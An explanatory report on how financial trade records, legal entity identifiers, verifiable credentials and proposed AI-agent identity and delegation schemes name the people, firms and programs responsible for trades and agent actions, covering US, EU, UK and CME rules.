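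On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which created the CAT. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that the SEC would own and run the system in place of 29 exchanges and associations, and that Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for it. Exchanges and brokers would report "substantially the same trade data" directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chose. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC hasn't said when it will decide.

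It is unclear how this would affect customer codes. Legis1 doesn't mention them, and "trade data" might not include the TIDs, which brokers send separately from their orders. The CAT plan defines the CCID by pointing to a paragraph of Rule 613, so rescinding the rule would remove that definition unless the SEC supplied another. Without a common customer code, regulators would again see Priya's two purchases of XYZ as trades by two unconnected accounts.

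If the SEC keeps the codes, it would also matter who holds the list that connects TIDs to CCIDs. The CAT's operator keeps it now, and regulators use the results. Under the proposal, the agency that investigates Priya could own that list as well. SIFMA raised the objection about following one person's trades, but it also wants the SEC to take direct control of the CAT, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*. SIFMA has also suggested that FINRA CAT, a FINRA company, could run the system for the SEC. Under that arrangement, the SEC might not hold the list itself.

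## When a trade record may name a person or an algorithm, which one is named?

The US codes described so far don't show which employee or program inside a firm chose a particular trade. EU and UK rules require firms to report that.

An investment firm in the EU that buys or sells a share, bond or derivative traded on a European market must normally send a report to its regulator by the end of the next working day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out what the report must contain. It has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Field 57 identifies the person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. According to the regulation's preamble, regulators need to be able to identify these people and algorithms because they "may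 be responsible for market abuse".

### Choosing the share and choosing the exchange

The investment decision is the choice to buy or sell a specific instrument. Execution covers the choice of exchange, the choice of another firm to pass the order to, and any conditions on how the order trades.

Suppose Dana and Lee, who handled the pension fund's order for XYZ, work for a firm in Dublin. Dana decided on the purchase, so the firm puts Dana in field 57. Lee belongs in field 59 only if Lee chose the exchange or set the conditions. If Lee just typed in what Dana dictated, Dana belongs in both fields. The report doesn't name Maria, who supervises them, because it has fields for the country of the branch that supervises Dana and Lee but not for the supervisor's name.

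The firm fills in field 57 only when it trades for itself or has discretion over a client's account. If the pension fund picks XYZ, the field stays empty. If the fund has authorised an outsider to decide, other fields identify that person. Field 57 covers an algorithm only if it is within the firm, so the field would also stay empty if a customer's own AI agent had picked the shares.

When two firms handle an order, each normally files its own report. If a fund manager picks a share and sends the order to a broker, the manager's report identifies who picked the share and who picked the broker, and the broker's report identifies who picked the exchange. The manager can instead pass its details to the broker, including the identifier of whoever made the investment decision, and the broker then reports for both. In the UK, only 138 firms received orders on these terms in 2025, according to *Improving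 the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), policy statement PS26/15 from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. Firms told the FCA that the arrangement requires contracts and the exchange of sensitive data.

Transaction reports cover only completed trades. *Identification of the relevant parties*, an article of Delegated Regulation 2017/580, requires exchanges and other trading venues to record who was responsible for the same two decisions on every order, whether or not it trades. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that use high-frequency trading techniques to keep similar records.

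### What the codes look like

A person's identifier starts with the two-letter code of their country of nationality. The rest is usually a number issued by that country, such as a tax or passport number. In an example from *Guidelines MiFID II transaction reporting* (2016), by the EU markets regulator ESMA, an American client living in Portugal has the identifier US123456789ZZ, which is "US" followed by a passport number. Staff identifiers follow the same format.

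For some nationalities, including Irish, firms build the code from the person's date of birth and the first five letters of each name, and fill any gaps with "#". If Dana Byrne was born on 12 May 1985 and Lee Walsh on 3 November 1990, their codes are:

```
IE19850512DANA#BYRNE
IE19901103LEE##WALSH
```

Unlike the Consolidated Audit Trail's scrambled tax numbers, these codes are readable. A regulator can see Dana's name without asking the firm, but anyone who steals the data can see it too. Passport numbers reveal less, but they can change at renewal, so one trader could have two codes over time.

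The firm chooses the code for an algorithm. The FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*, part of the UK version of Regulation 2017/589, allows up to 50 characters. Suppose the Dublin firm uses REBAL02 for a program that adjusts clients' portfolios and ROUTE07 for one that splits orders among exchanges. The firm must use each code consistently and can never reuse REBAL02 for a different program, even after retiring the original, so the code in an old record still identifies the right program.

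Another firm could have a REBAL02, so a regulator has to read the code together with the reporting firm's Legal Entity Identifier. The regulator then has to ask the firm what REBAL02 does. The code must be unique for each "set of code or trading strategy", but the regulation doesn't specify how much a program must change before it needs a new code. A firm that treats REBAL02 as the name of a strategy might therefore rewrite much of the program and still report it as REBAL02.

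European exchanges generally let members put a short number in each order instead of the full identifier. The member separately gives the exchange a list that matches the numbers to people and algorithms. For example, 1042 might stand for Dana and 2007 for REBAL02. This shortens order messages and keeps Dana's date of birth out of them, but it adds another code to look up, and the member could match 1042 to the wrong person.

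### Four combinations

Here is how the Dublin firm would fill in the fields when it has discretion over the account:

| What happened | Investment decision (field 57) | Execution (field 59) | Branch supervising execution (field 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana picks XYZ and Lee chooses the exchange | IE19850512DANA#BYRNE | IE19901103LEE##WALSH | IE |
| Dana picks XYZ and ROUTE07 chooses the exchanges | IE19850512DANA#BYRNE | ROUTE07 | (empty) |
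| REBAL02 picks XYZ and Lee chooses the exchange | REBAL02 | IE19901103LEE##WALSH | IE |
| REBAL02 picks XYZ and ROUTE07 chooses the exchanges | REBAL02 | ROUTE07 | (empty) |

The guidelines tell firms to leave field 60 empty when an algorithm handled the execution, because the field concerns the branch that supervises a person. A report on a fully automated trade therefore identifies the firm and its programs but none of its staff.

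### Who is "primarily responsible"?

Some trades don't fit into one row of the table. For example, Lee might choose ROUTE07 and set a maximum price, but let the program pick the exchanges. Each field can hold only one answer, so the firm must decide whether Lee or ROUTE07 was primarily responsible for the execution, using criteria that it set in advance and applies consistently.

The regulation lets each firm choose its criteria. One firm might name the program because the program picked the exchanges, while another might name the trader, who chose the program and set its limits. Both could comply, even though their reports of the same events would differ. An investigator who finds ROUTE07 in field 59 still needs the firm's criteria to know how much Lee did.

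Requiring firms to set the criteria in advance makes it harder for them to choose whom or what to blame after a trade goes wrong. Otherwise, a firm could name a program to protect a senior trader, or name a junior trader to protect the program's developers. A firm could still adopt criteria that favour one kind of answer from the start, but it would then have to apply them to its good trades too.

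When several people make an investment decision together, the regulation requires the firm to identify the person with primary responsibility. If five members of a committee vote to buy XYZ, for example, that person might be the chair. The regulation has no matching provision for an investment decision that a person and an algorithm share.

This gap matters more when people give software broad instructions. Suppose Dana tells an AI agent to reduce a portfolio's exposure to airlines, and the agent decides which airline shares to sell. Field 57 is for whoever decides to buy or sell "a specific financial instrument", and Dana didn't specify one. If the agent counts as a computer algorithm, as seems likely, the natural reading is that the field should contain the agent's code and not identify Dana. If Dana had to approve each sale, the firm would have a stronger case for naming Dana, even if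 Dana approved fifty sales in a minute.

### Who answers for REBAL02?

The report identifies the firm that filed it, so a regulator would start there. Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep records that connect their algorithms to people. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each algorithm before the firm uses it. The firm must record each material change to the software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order it sends to a trading venue.

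If REBAL02 sold the wrong shares on 3 March, the regulator could therefore ask the firm who approved the version running that day and which desk was using it. The answers might lead to two different people, and neither is necessarily to blame. The answers also depend on the firm's own records, so if these are poor or falsified, the regulator may be unable to trace the code to the people.

In the US, FINRA instead requires brokers to register the staff primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic strategies for trading shares, as well as those who supervise or direct that work day to day. These staff must pass an exam, and FINRA can discipline them personally. But registration doesn't put an identifying code on orders. If Dana is a registered developer, FINRA's records show that Dana is qualified but don't show whether Dana wrote the program behind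 a particular trade.

Firms can also be fined for errors in their programs. National Law Review's *CME Group Warns Market Participants to Supervise Automated Trading Systems* (2015) describes a case at CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges. A trading firm was fined $125,000 after a programming error made its system send more than 27,000 requests in one day for the exchange to resend data. CME has used its rule against failing to diligently supervise "employees and agents" to discipline firms over their automated systems.

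More recently, WH Trading agreed to pay $30,000 after a CME panel found that its automated system had entered quotes that sent abnormal prices to the market, according to FX News Group's *WH Trading to pay $30k fine for alleged CME rule violations*. The firm neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

### The person watching the program

By contrast, CME's Rule 576 requires every order sent to Globex, the exchange's electronic trading system, to carry an operator ID that stands for a person or a team. According to CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020), an order from an automated system must carry the ID of whoever is responsible for monitoring the system at the time. A separate marker shows whether a person or a program generated the order.

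Suppose Dana starts a futures program in the morning and Lee takes over monitoring it at 6 p.m. Under the CME rules, the program's orders at 5 p.m. must carry Dana's ID, and its orders at 7 p.m. must carry Lee's. Under the European rules, both sets of orders could carry the program's code. The CME record makes it easier to find someone who could have stopped the program, but that person may not have designed it or chosen to run it. The European record is better for comparing everything one program did, whoever was on duty.

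CME's ID identifies the people operating a system, not the person who answers for it within the business. People who run and monitor a system together can share a team ID. The firm must name a head trader for the team, normally its most senior member or the person primarily responsible for its activities. A manager who is financially responsible for the system but isn't working on a shift can't be named as its head trader. When the team changes at the end of a shift, the orders must carry a different ID.

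CME also tries to stop firms from stretching these IDs too far:

- A firm can't put all its operators under one team ID if they run different systems or work different shifts.
- A team member who enters an order by hand must use an individual ID, not the team's.
- One person may cover a system for longer than a normal shift, but must be able to show an effective way of monitoring it the whole time.

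The IDs aren't visible to other traders. Clearing members, the firms that handle trades with the exchange's clearing house, must give CME the name behind an ID immediately when asked and keep records of past IDs for at least five years. The arrangement is weaker when an intermediary pools its customers' trades in one account without disclosing who they are, because the clearing member's own records then don't have to include the names. The clearing member must still be able to get the names or make the intermediary provide them.

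Rule 576 bans people from letting anyone else enter orders under their ID. It also requires up-to-date registrations for the IDs that firms must register with the exchange. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2022) records that CME disciplined a member firm, Tanius Technology, in September 2022 for violating both this rule and the duty to supervise. The two violations are closely related because an exchange can't easily check who was supervising a trading system if its orders carry the wrong person's ID. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2024) lists a Rule 576 violation by Citigroup Global Markets.

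### When the record says only "a person"

The UK has decided to stop collecting the identities of some human decision-makers. Exchanges and other trading venues file transaction reports for members that the UK reporting rules don't cover, such as many foreign firms. To complete fields 57 and 59, a venue currently has to collect personal details about those firms' traders.

The FCA's policy statement, published in August 2026, gives two reasons for changing this. The FCA's work with trading venues suggested that requiring personal details may be discouraging non-UK firms from trading in the UK. The details are also prone to errors because the venues don't directly oversee the traders. The FCA found the information useful but concluded that its value might not justify these drawbacks. Most firms and venues that responded agreed, and some venues complained that they had no practical way to make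 other firms supply accurate information on time.

Under the new rules, a venue will enter the code NPEX when a person made the decision. NPEX means that a natural person was responsible but the venue doesn't have to identify them. If the FCA needs the name, it will ask the trader's firm or, for a non-UK firm, work with other public authorities. Venues must still identify algorithms.

Suppose Dana moves to a firm in Boston that trades on a London exchange. Today the exchange's report would contain IE19850512DANA#BYRNE. Under the new rules, it will contain NPEX if Dana picks the shares and REBAL02 if the firm's program does. The report will then distinguish between programs but not between traders.

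This removes more information than the US decision to take names out of the Consolidated Audit Trail, which still has a distinct code for each customer. NPEX is the same for everyone. If one trader at the Boston firm bought shares before five different takeovers, the reports would show five decisions by natural persons. An investigator would have to ask the firm whether the same person made them all, which would alert the firm.

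The FCA's reasoning still makes sense for these reports. The trader's employer is much better placed than an exchange to know who made a decision, and a wrong identifier can point investigators at an innocent person. A distinct code for each trader, without personal details, would have kept each trader's trades linked, but the venue would still have had to rely on the foreign firm to assign the codes correctly.

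The change doesn't apply when UK investment firms report their own trades. They will still have to identify the people and algorithms behind their decisions, even though the FCA is cutting the number of fields in a report from 65 to 52. The FCA also refused requests from some venues to stop identifying their members' underlying clients, because it thought losing that information would make market abuse much harder to detect.

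A firm can give a client direct electronic access, which lets the client send orders to a market using the firm's trading code. Firms currently enter NORE in the execution field for these trades, a general code for execution decisions made outside the firm. Another new code, DEAU, will replace NORE for these trades and show regulators that the client had direct access, but not whether the client was using a keyboard or a program.

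The new regime starts on 3 April 2028. In August, the FCA said it would publish a draft of the technical format and guidelines in October 2026.

### The EU's slower review

The EU hasn't adopted an equivalent to NPEX. In June 2025, ESMA paused its plans to change the rules on transaction reports and exchanges' order records, as Global Trading's *ESMA consults on how to simplify transaction reporting* explains. ESMA wanted to consider a broader simplification first, including a system in which firms would report each trade only once.

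ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), published in July, recommends the single-report system. It also lists optional fields, such as the short-sale marker, that national regulators should stop prioritising when enforcing the current rules. The investment-decision and execution fields aren't on the list. ESMA also wants firms to keep providing personal information where the rules require it, even if one firm reports on another's behalf in future. Firms had told ESMA that exchanging this information with each other raised operational, legal and data protection concerns, similar to those the FCA heard.

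ESMA has put off wider decisions about removing fields until it designs the new reporting templates, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* (2026). Under its optimistic timetable, the necessary legislation would be in place by mid-2028 and the templates would be ready by mid-2029. The new system would start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest. Unless the EU changes the fields sooner, the Boston firm will face different rules in London and Paris from April 2028. For Dana's trades, the London exchange will report only that a person made the decision, while the Paris exchange will still have to identify Dana.

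## How does a legal entity identifier name the responsible firm, and can an agent carry one?

A regulator also needs the reporting firm's Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) to interpret REBAL02 in a European trade report. An LEI is a 20-character code for one legal entity, such as a company, partnership or fund. Anyone can look it up for free in a public register, whereas brokers' customer records and the SEC's large trader filings are confidential.

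The G20 group of large economies set up the system after the 2008 financial crisis to make markets more transparent and reduce systemic risk, according to Martech Zone, a marketing technology website. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that year, regulators and other banks struggled to add up what its many subsidiaries owed, partly because those subsidiaries had no common codes. The nonprofit Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) now runs the system under a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. GLEIF allows each entity only one code.

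### Checking the code

GLEIF doesn't hand out the codes itself. It relies on approved issuers, and the first four characters normally show which issuer assigned the code. LEI ROC, the oversight committee, sets out the structure, which looks like this for 5493001KJTIIGC8Y1R12:

| Characters | In this code | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5493 | Prefix of the issuer that first assigned the code |
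| 5 and 6 | 00 | Reserved, always zero |
| 7 to 18 | 1KJTIIGC8Y1R | Identifies the entity |
| 19 and 20 | 12 | Check digits |

A company can move its record to another issuer and keep the same code, so the prefix doesn't show who maintains the entry now.

To test the check digits, a computer replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z:

```
5493001KJTIIGC8Y1R12
5493001 20 19 29 18 18 16 12 8 34 1 27 12
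```

Without the spaces, the second line is a 29-digit number. Dividing it by 97 leaves a remainder of 1, so the code passes. The issuer chooses the last two digits to produce that remainder. With 00 in their place, the remainder would be 86, so the last two digits are 98 minus 86, or 12.

If a clerk swaps the K and the J, the remainder becomes 17 and the computer can reject the code immediately. The CAT probably wouldn't catch the same kind of mistake in a customer's tax number.

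The arithmetic test can't show whether the person using a code has any right to it. This code belongs to Bloomberg Finance L.P., part of the financial data group, as leikode.no's *Bloomberg Finance L.P* shows. But Hood (2026), in *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)*, a technical proposal for AI agents, assigns it to an example company called "Acme Bank, N.A." Another sample code in Hood's document, 5299002IZHCT9HFFP822, leaves a remainder of 48, so it can't be a valid LEI. A computer that only did the arithmetic would reject that code but accept Bloomberg's code under Acme Bank's name.

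### What the register shows

The register entry for Bloomberg Finance L.P. gives its official name, legal form, creation date in 2007 and number in Delaware's company records. Its legal address is care of Corporation Service Company in Wilmington, a firm that accepts legal papers for other companies. An investigator could send a letter there but would not learn where the staff work.

The holder has to renew the LEI every year and confirm that the details are still correct. Bloomberg Finance L.P.'s next renewal is due on 25 January 2027. The register has separate fields for whether the entity still exists and whether its LEI is up to date, because a company can stop renewing without closing down. *1020 Jennings Avenue, LP*, a page on LEIScan, which republishes register data, lists a partnership that missed its renewal in August 2019 as active and its LEI as lapsed.

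A lapsed entry still gives an investigator a name and a company number to start from, but its address and ownership details may be years out of date.

The register also shows how well the issuer could confirm the details. The Jennings Avenue entry is marked "fully corroborated", while another LEIScan entry is marked "entity supplied only", which suggests that the details rest on the holder's word. GLEIF also checks the issuers' data. Bloomberg is an issuer as well as a holder, and GLEIF's *Bloomberg Data Quality Report* (2025) gives it an average score of 99.99 for September 2025. That score is reassuring about the records, but it doesn't show whether someone else is using a company's code.

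Register entries can also include a company's owners. If Calder, the invented fund group, registers its three subsidiaries, each will have its own LEI, and the ownership data can link all three to Calder. Unlike the large trader identification number, this data doesn't show who decides on trades, so a client's entry wouldn't lead to an outside adviser such as Wellington Management.

### How many trading customers have an LEI

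Most companies in the CAT don't have an LEI. According to the SEC's January 2026 order, which ended the reporting of customers' names, only 37,627 of 4,243,672 US legal entities had one, or fewer than 1 in 100. Among foreign legal entities, 36,121 of 143,793 had one, or about a quarter.

These figures count customers, not trades. Companies with LEIs could account for much of the trading, since US and European derivatives reporting rules already require the code, but the totals aren't enough to confirm that. Still, an investigator who picks a company at random from the CAT will usually have no LEI to look up.

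The Financial Information Forum, the industry group that wanted to drop large trader numbers from the CAT, also wanted to drop LEIs. The New York Stock Exchange's group of exchanges said that removing LEIs would not affect its regulatory functions. This is plausible because the group already gets customers' names from brokers. But in a joint response to comments, the exchanges and FINRA cited LEIs as one way for regulators to find a company's name now that the CAT doesn't store it.

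The SEC kept the field. It accepted that removing the field might save money, but thought LEIs could make companies easier to identify without their names, especially those with many sub-accounts and sub-entities.

### Proving that a company is the one named

GLEIF addresses the Acme Bank problem with the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a digital credential that a company can use to prove that an LEI is its own. The credential relies on digital signatures, which a signer produces with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

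Suppose Maria's brokerage wants a vLEI. The chain of signatures would run as follows:

1. GLEIF accredits an issuer, called a Qualified vLEI Issuer, and vouches for it with a signed credential.
2. The issuer signs a credential for the brokerage that contains its LEI.
3. The brokerage signs a credential for Maria that states her role there.

Someone who receives a document signed by Maria can check each signature back to GLEIF. Acme Bank could copy Bloomberg's LEI from the register, but it couldn't sign with Bloomberg's secret key.

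There are two main kinds of role credential. An official-role credential is for a post on an international standard list, such as chief executive. An engagement-role credential is for a role the company defines, and the company can give one to an outsider, such as a business partner. Maria runs a trading desk, so she would probably have an engagement-role credential. These credentials can identify a person within a firm, which an ordinary LEI can't do.

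The brokerage can revoke Maria's credential when she leaves. A company that receives a payment instruction today needs to know whether her credential is valid now, while an investigator studying an order from March needs to know whether it was valid then, so the credential's history matters as much as its current status. If the brokerage forgets to revoke the credential, or a thief copies Maria's key, the signatures will still look genuine.

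### A mandate for an agent

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper published in September, proposes extending this chain to AI agents. A person with a role credential would issue the agent an Agent Mandate Credential, which would set out what the agent may do, how much it may spend, whom it may deal with and when its authority ends.

In the paper's main example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to make foreign exchange transfers up to a limit. To make a transfer, the agent sends the payment company its instruction along with credentials for the officer's company, the officer and itself. The payment company checks the signatures and confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and that the transfer is within the limit. It then makes the payment, and the agent's action goes into a signed log.

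The agent never needs the company's bank password, and an investigator could trace the log entry from the agent to the officer and the company without relying on the company's private list of agents.

The paper argues that this is more practical than giving every agent its own permanent identity. An agent's model, tools and instructions can change at any time, so it's hard to decide when it has become a different agent. The company and the officer change less often. GLEIF therefore suggests focusing on who controls an agent and what it's allowed to do.

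That reasoning is sound, but the mandate would show only that the officer authorised an agent, not that the software running on the day was the software the officer had in mind. GLEIF lists this as an open problem. Also, if a cloud company hosts the agent and keeps its signing key, an intruder in the company's systems could sign payments that appear to come from the agent.

A valid mandate doesn't show that a payment was within the limits. Suppose an officer's mandate lets an agent transfer up to €5 million a day. The agent moves €4 million in the morning and asks to move another €2 million at 3 p.m. The credential is genuine and the second payment is below €5 million, but it should fail because it would bring the day's total to €6 million. Someone has to keep that total. GLEIF lists five parties that could: the company's bank, the payment network, an identity network such as GLEIF, a payment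 startup, and the company itself. If the company does it, investigators will depend on the company's own records to find out whether its agent exceeded the limit.

The Agent Mandate Credential is still a proposal. GLEIF hasn't defined its exact fields or a standard way for payment companies to check it, and says the model can't scale without a standard check. The basic design is also unsettled, since one chapter of the proposal puts the agent's permissions in a separate credential linked to the mandate, while an annex puts them in the mandate itself.

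GLEIF also runs the system it recommends, and would become more important if agents needed LEIs. The paper's contributors include people from Curvy Protocol and Terminal 3, and it uses Terminal 3's security product as an example. According to a disclaimer, the paper doesn't represent GLEIF's official position. The paper isn't a neutral comparison of the options, though that doesn't make its design wrong.

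### What each level of proof shows

Hood's proposal gives more detail on how an agent would carry an LEI. It builds on the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), Hood's own proposed rules for how agents exchange requests. Hood posted the latest version on 30 October 2026 as a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can post such a draft, and no IETF group has adopted this one. It expires on 3 May 2027 unless Hood updates it.

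Each agent would have an ID that leads to a signed identity document, and the document's owner field could contain an LEI. An earlier version put the owner in the header of each request, but Hood withdrew that design. The recipient now looks up the agent's ID and reads the LEI in the document.

Hood describes three levels of proof that a recipient could rely on:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
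|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own checks, made outside AGTP | The recipient has vetted the company | That the company deployed this agent |
| An LEI in the agent's identity document | The document's issuer recorded the company as the owner, and the company is in the register | That the company agreed |
| A vLEI linked to the agent's ID | The company has a genuine credential and, if role credentials are included, a particular person authorised the agent | That this person chose or watched a particular action |

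An LEI alone does not reliably identify the firm responsible for an agent. If an identity document listed Acme Bank with Bloomberg's LEI, checking the name against the register would expose the mismatch. But a dishonest issuer could put both Bloomberg's name and its LEI in the document. The signature would be valid, the names would match, and the entry would lead an investigator to a company that had nothing to do with the agent.

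A vLEI should prevent this, though Hood's version seems to leave a gap. Role credentials are optional, and so is the authorisation credential, in which an officer approves one specific agent by its ID. Without that approval, the recipient can confirm that the company's credential is genuine, but has to trust that whoever issued the agent's certificate attached the credential to the right agent. A cautious recipient would require the authorisation credential.

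Hood also goes too far in saying that a vLEI proves the company is "a regulated legal entity". A company doesn't need a financial regulator to get an LEI, and a vLEI confirms its identity but not its good conduct.

The draft's treatment of failed checks would help investigators. If the register is unreachable, the result is "indeterminate", and the recipient can't record it as valid. A recipient that accepts the request anyway must record that it did so. The recipient must also state, in its records or its policy, which level of proof it used. An investigator could then see whether the recipient had verified the company or only looked it up.

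The draft treats a lapsed LEI as invalid. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to accept a new request, but not for investigations. The Jennings Avenue partnership still existed after it missed its renewal, and its old code still leads to its name.

### Identifying the agent itself

An LEI can't distinguish between two agents that belong to the same company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The same system can behave very differently in two sessions, because the users give different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of the sessions.

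The ID would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. It could also include or link to the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance created or that created it.

These links between agents are useful when one agent starts many others. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different AI companies. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its calls. After victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, which follow the links back to the original agent and the user. The example involves no LEI, and identifying the user depends on an AI company's private customer records, much as tracing a CAT customer code depends on a broker's.

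Chan and colleagues describe three ways to cheat such a system:

- An attacker alters an ID on its way to the recipient.
- An attacker creates a false ID and claims that someone else issued it.
- An attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent.

Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with the first two, and existing methods for tying an ID to a particular output can help with the third. All of these defences assume an honest and careful issuer. If an issuer signs an ID that names the wrong owner, the ID still passes every check, which is the same problem as the false Bloomberg entry.

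The paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and argues that services should still admit agents without IDs. It also warns against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, since an attacker could misuse someone else's ID and get an innocent person accused. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could be stolen, and that IDs which depend on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for public keys, would share those organisations' security weaknesses. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identity systems would work at scale.

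### Signed requests and card payments

An agent can also identify itself by signing the requests it sends to websites. The company behind the agent publishes a public key, the agent signs with the matching secret key, and the website checks the signature. A signature is stronger identification than the usual program name in the request, which any program can copy. But it identifies only whoever controls the key, so the website may learn which company's agent platform sent the request without learning which customer was using it.

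For private shoppers, card networks can provide a more complete trail than an LEI could because they already have customer records. GLEIF reports that Visa's agent payment system has handled real transactions since December 2025 and that Mastercard's Agent Pay is also in operation. The bank that issued the card can trace a payment to the account holder. This shows who was paying, but not necessarily who runs the agent.

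Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, adds a record of what the shopper agreed to. The shopper can confirm a particular purchase or approve rules under which the agent may buy something later. Google intends the record to leave an audit trail, from the shopper's request to the payment, that nobody can plausibly deny.

These systems are at very different stages:

| System | Status in late 2026 |
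|---|---|
| LEI | In use, and mandatory in many financial reports |
| vLEI and role credentials | Working system with accredited issuers |
| Agent Mandate Credential | Proposal with outlines for pilot projects |
| LEIs in Hood's agent protocol | Individual draft |
| Instance IDs from Chan and colleagues | Research proposal |
| Visa and Mastercard agent payments | In use |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Published protocol |

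### Shell companies and private individuals

A valid LEI can lead an investigator to a shell company and no further. Suppose Calder sets up a subsidiary, Calder Automation, with no staff and almost no money, and deploys its agents through it. The LEI, the vLEI and the agent's mandate could all be genuine, and an investigator would easily reach Calder Automation. The ownership data might then lead to Calder. But if the real backer were a private person, or controlled the company through contracts instead of shares, there might be no parent company to find.

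The role credential would help if it identified someone who ran the business. But the shell company's only officer could be a hired director who signs whatever they are sent. The audit trail would then end with a real person at a real company, though neither had chosen what the agent did.

Most private individuals can't get an LEI, but ISO (2019), the international standards body that defines the code, clarified that people acting in a business capacity count as legal entities. A freelance programmer could therefore get an LEI for an agent that does client work, but not for one that books family holidays.

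Someone who uses an AI company's agent can be traced through their account with the company, but someone who runs an agent on their own computer may have no such account. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates automatically, so that these users could obtain IDs without going through an AI company. Let's Encrypt confirms that someone controls a website without checking who they are, so an equally automatic service for agents would probably produce pseudonymous identifiers.

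### Agents that last for minutes

An LEI belongs to a company that may exist for decades, but an agent may exist for only one task. Suppose Calder's payment agent starts 200 sub-agents to check invoices, each running for three minutes. Calder could give them all the main agent's credential. An auditor could then trace any payment to Calder and the officer who authorised the main agent, but not to the sub-agent that approved the invoice, just as a shared office door code doesn't show who opened the door.

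For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend IDs that distinguish between otherwise identical agents. If Calder follows that advice, it needs 200 credentials within a few minutes and can't wait for an outside issuer to approve each one. The vLEI system helps by letting a company issue some role credentials itself. But GLEIF hasn't decided whether an agent with a mandate may pass part of its authority to sub-agents, or whether each sub-agent would need its own mandate from a person.

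Checking a long chain of signatures for every small payment takes time and money, so a payment company may reuse the results of recent checks. If it reuses them for ten minutes, it could accept an agent's payments for up to ten minutes after the officer has revoked the agent's mandate. GLEIF suggests setting an explicit limit on how old these results can be and deciding in advance who bears any resulting losses.

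The payment company's log should therefore record when it last checked the mandate as well as when it made the payment. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a payment at 3:07 and a revocation at 3:02 can't tell whether the payment company relied on an old result or ignored a new one.

Calder would also need to keep its list of sub-agents long after they had finished. Chan and colleagues compare this to the rules requiring financial institutions to keep records for set periods. If Calder deletes the list at the end of each job, the log will still contain a unique code for the sub-agent that approved an invoice, but nobody will be able to tell which task it was doing or which agent started it.

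## How can an agent's log entry name the human it acted for and the human who answers for it?

An ID for each of Calder's 200 sub-agents would show which program approved an invoice, but not which employee asked for the work or who answers for the program. At many companies the log doesn't identify the program either, because the agent logged in as someone or something else.

Suppose Dana, the representative at the brokerage, asks an AI agent to look up the pension fund's contact details. The agent needs access to the client database, and the quickest solution is to let it use Dana's login. The database then records that Dana read the file. If the brokerage instead gives all its agents one shared key, the database records only the key's name, such as svc-agents.

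### How often agents borrow a login

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online about the identities their organisations' agents typically act under (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). Of the respondents, 43% named a shared or generic service account, 31% a human user's identity, 52% an application or workload identity, and 36% a dedicated agent identity, while 12% weren't sure. The figures add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods.

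The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) leads with a survey figure of 68%. This counts everyone who didn't say they could tell agents from humans "very clearly", so it probably includes organisations that usually can. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly.

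The Cloud Security Alliance ran an earlier survey in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses. Strata, which sells identity software and commissioned the survey, reports that only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a human sponsor. It also reports that 44% used static API keys (fixed passwords for programs) for their agents and 35% used shared service accounts. The 28% is close to the 25% who agreed strongly in January, so perhaps a quarter of organisations are confident that they can trace an agent's action, and many more think they probably could.

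Both surveys collected opinions, and neither checked any logs. Aembit, which sells access controls for AI agents, paid for the January survey and helped write its questions. In that survey, 18% of respondents said their organisation used no AI agents, so some answers may describe plans. The surveys are good evidence that borrowed logins are common, but they can't show how many log entries have the wrong name.

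### A token with two names

A delegation token has separate entries for the person and the agent, so the agent can log in as itself on the person's behalf. The token builds on OAuth, the family of standards behind the screens where people allow an app to read their calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the relevant standard, which the IETF published in January 2020 as RFC 8693.

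Dana's request would work like this:

1. Dana logs in, and the brokerage's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, provides one that identifies Dana.
2. The agent has its own token, which identifies the agent.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and requests a new one for the client database. Dana's is the "subject token", for the party on whose behalf the agent is working. The agent's is the "actor token", for the party that will act.
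4. The server checks both tokens and the brokerage's policy on what this agent may do for Dana. If everything is in order, it signs a new token that identifies both of them.
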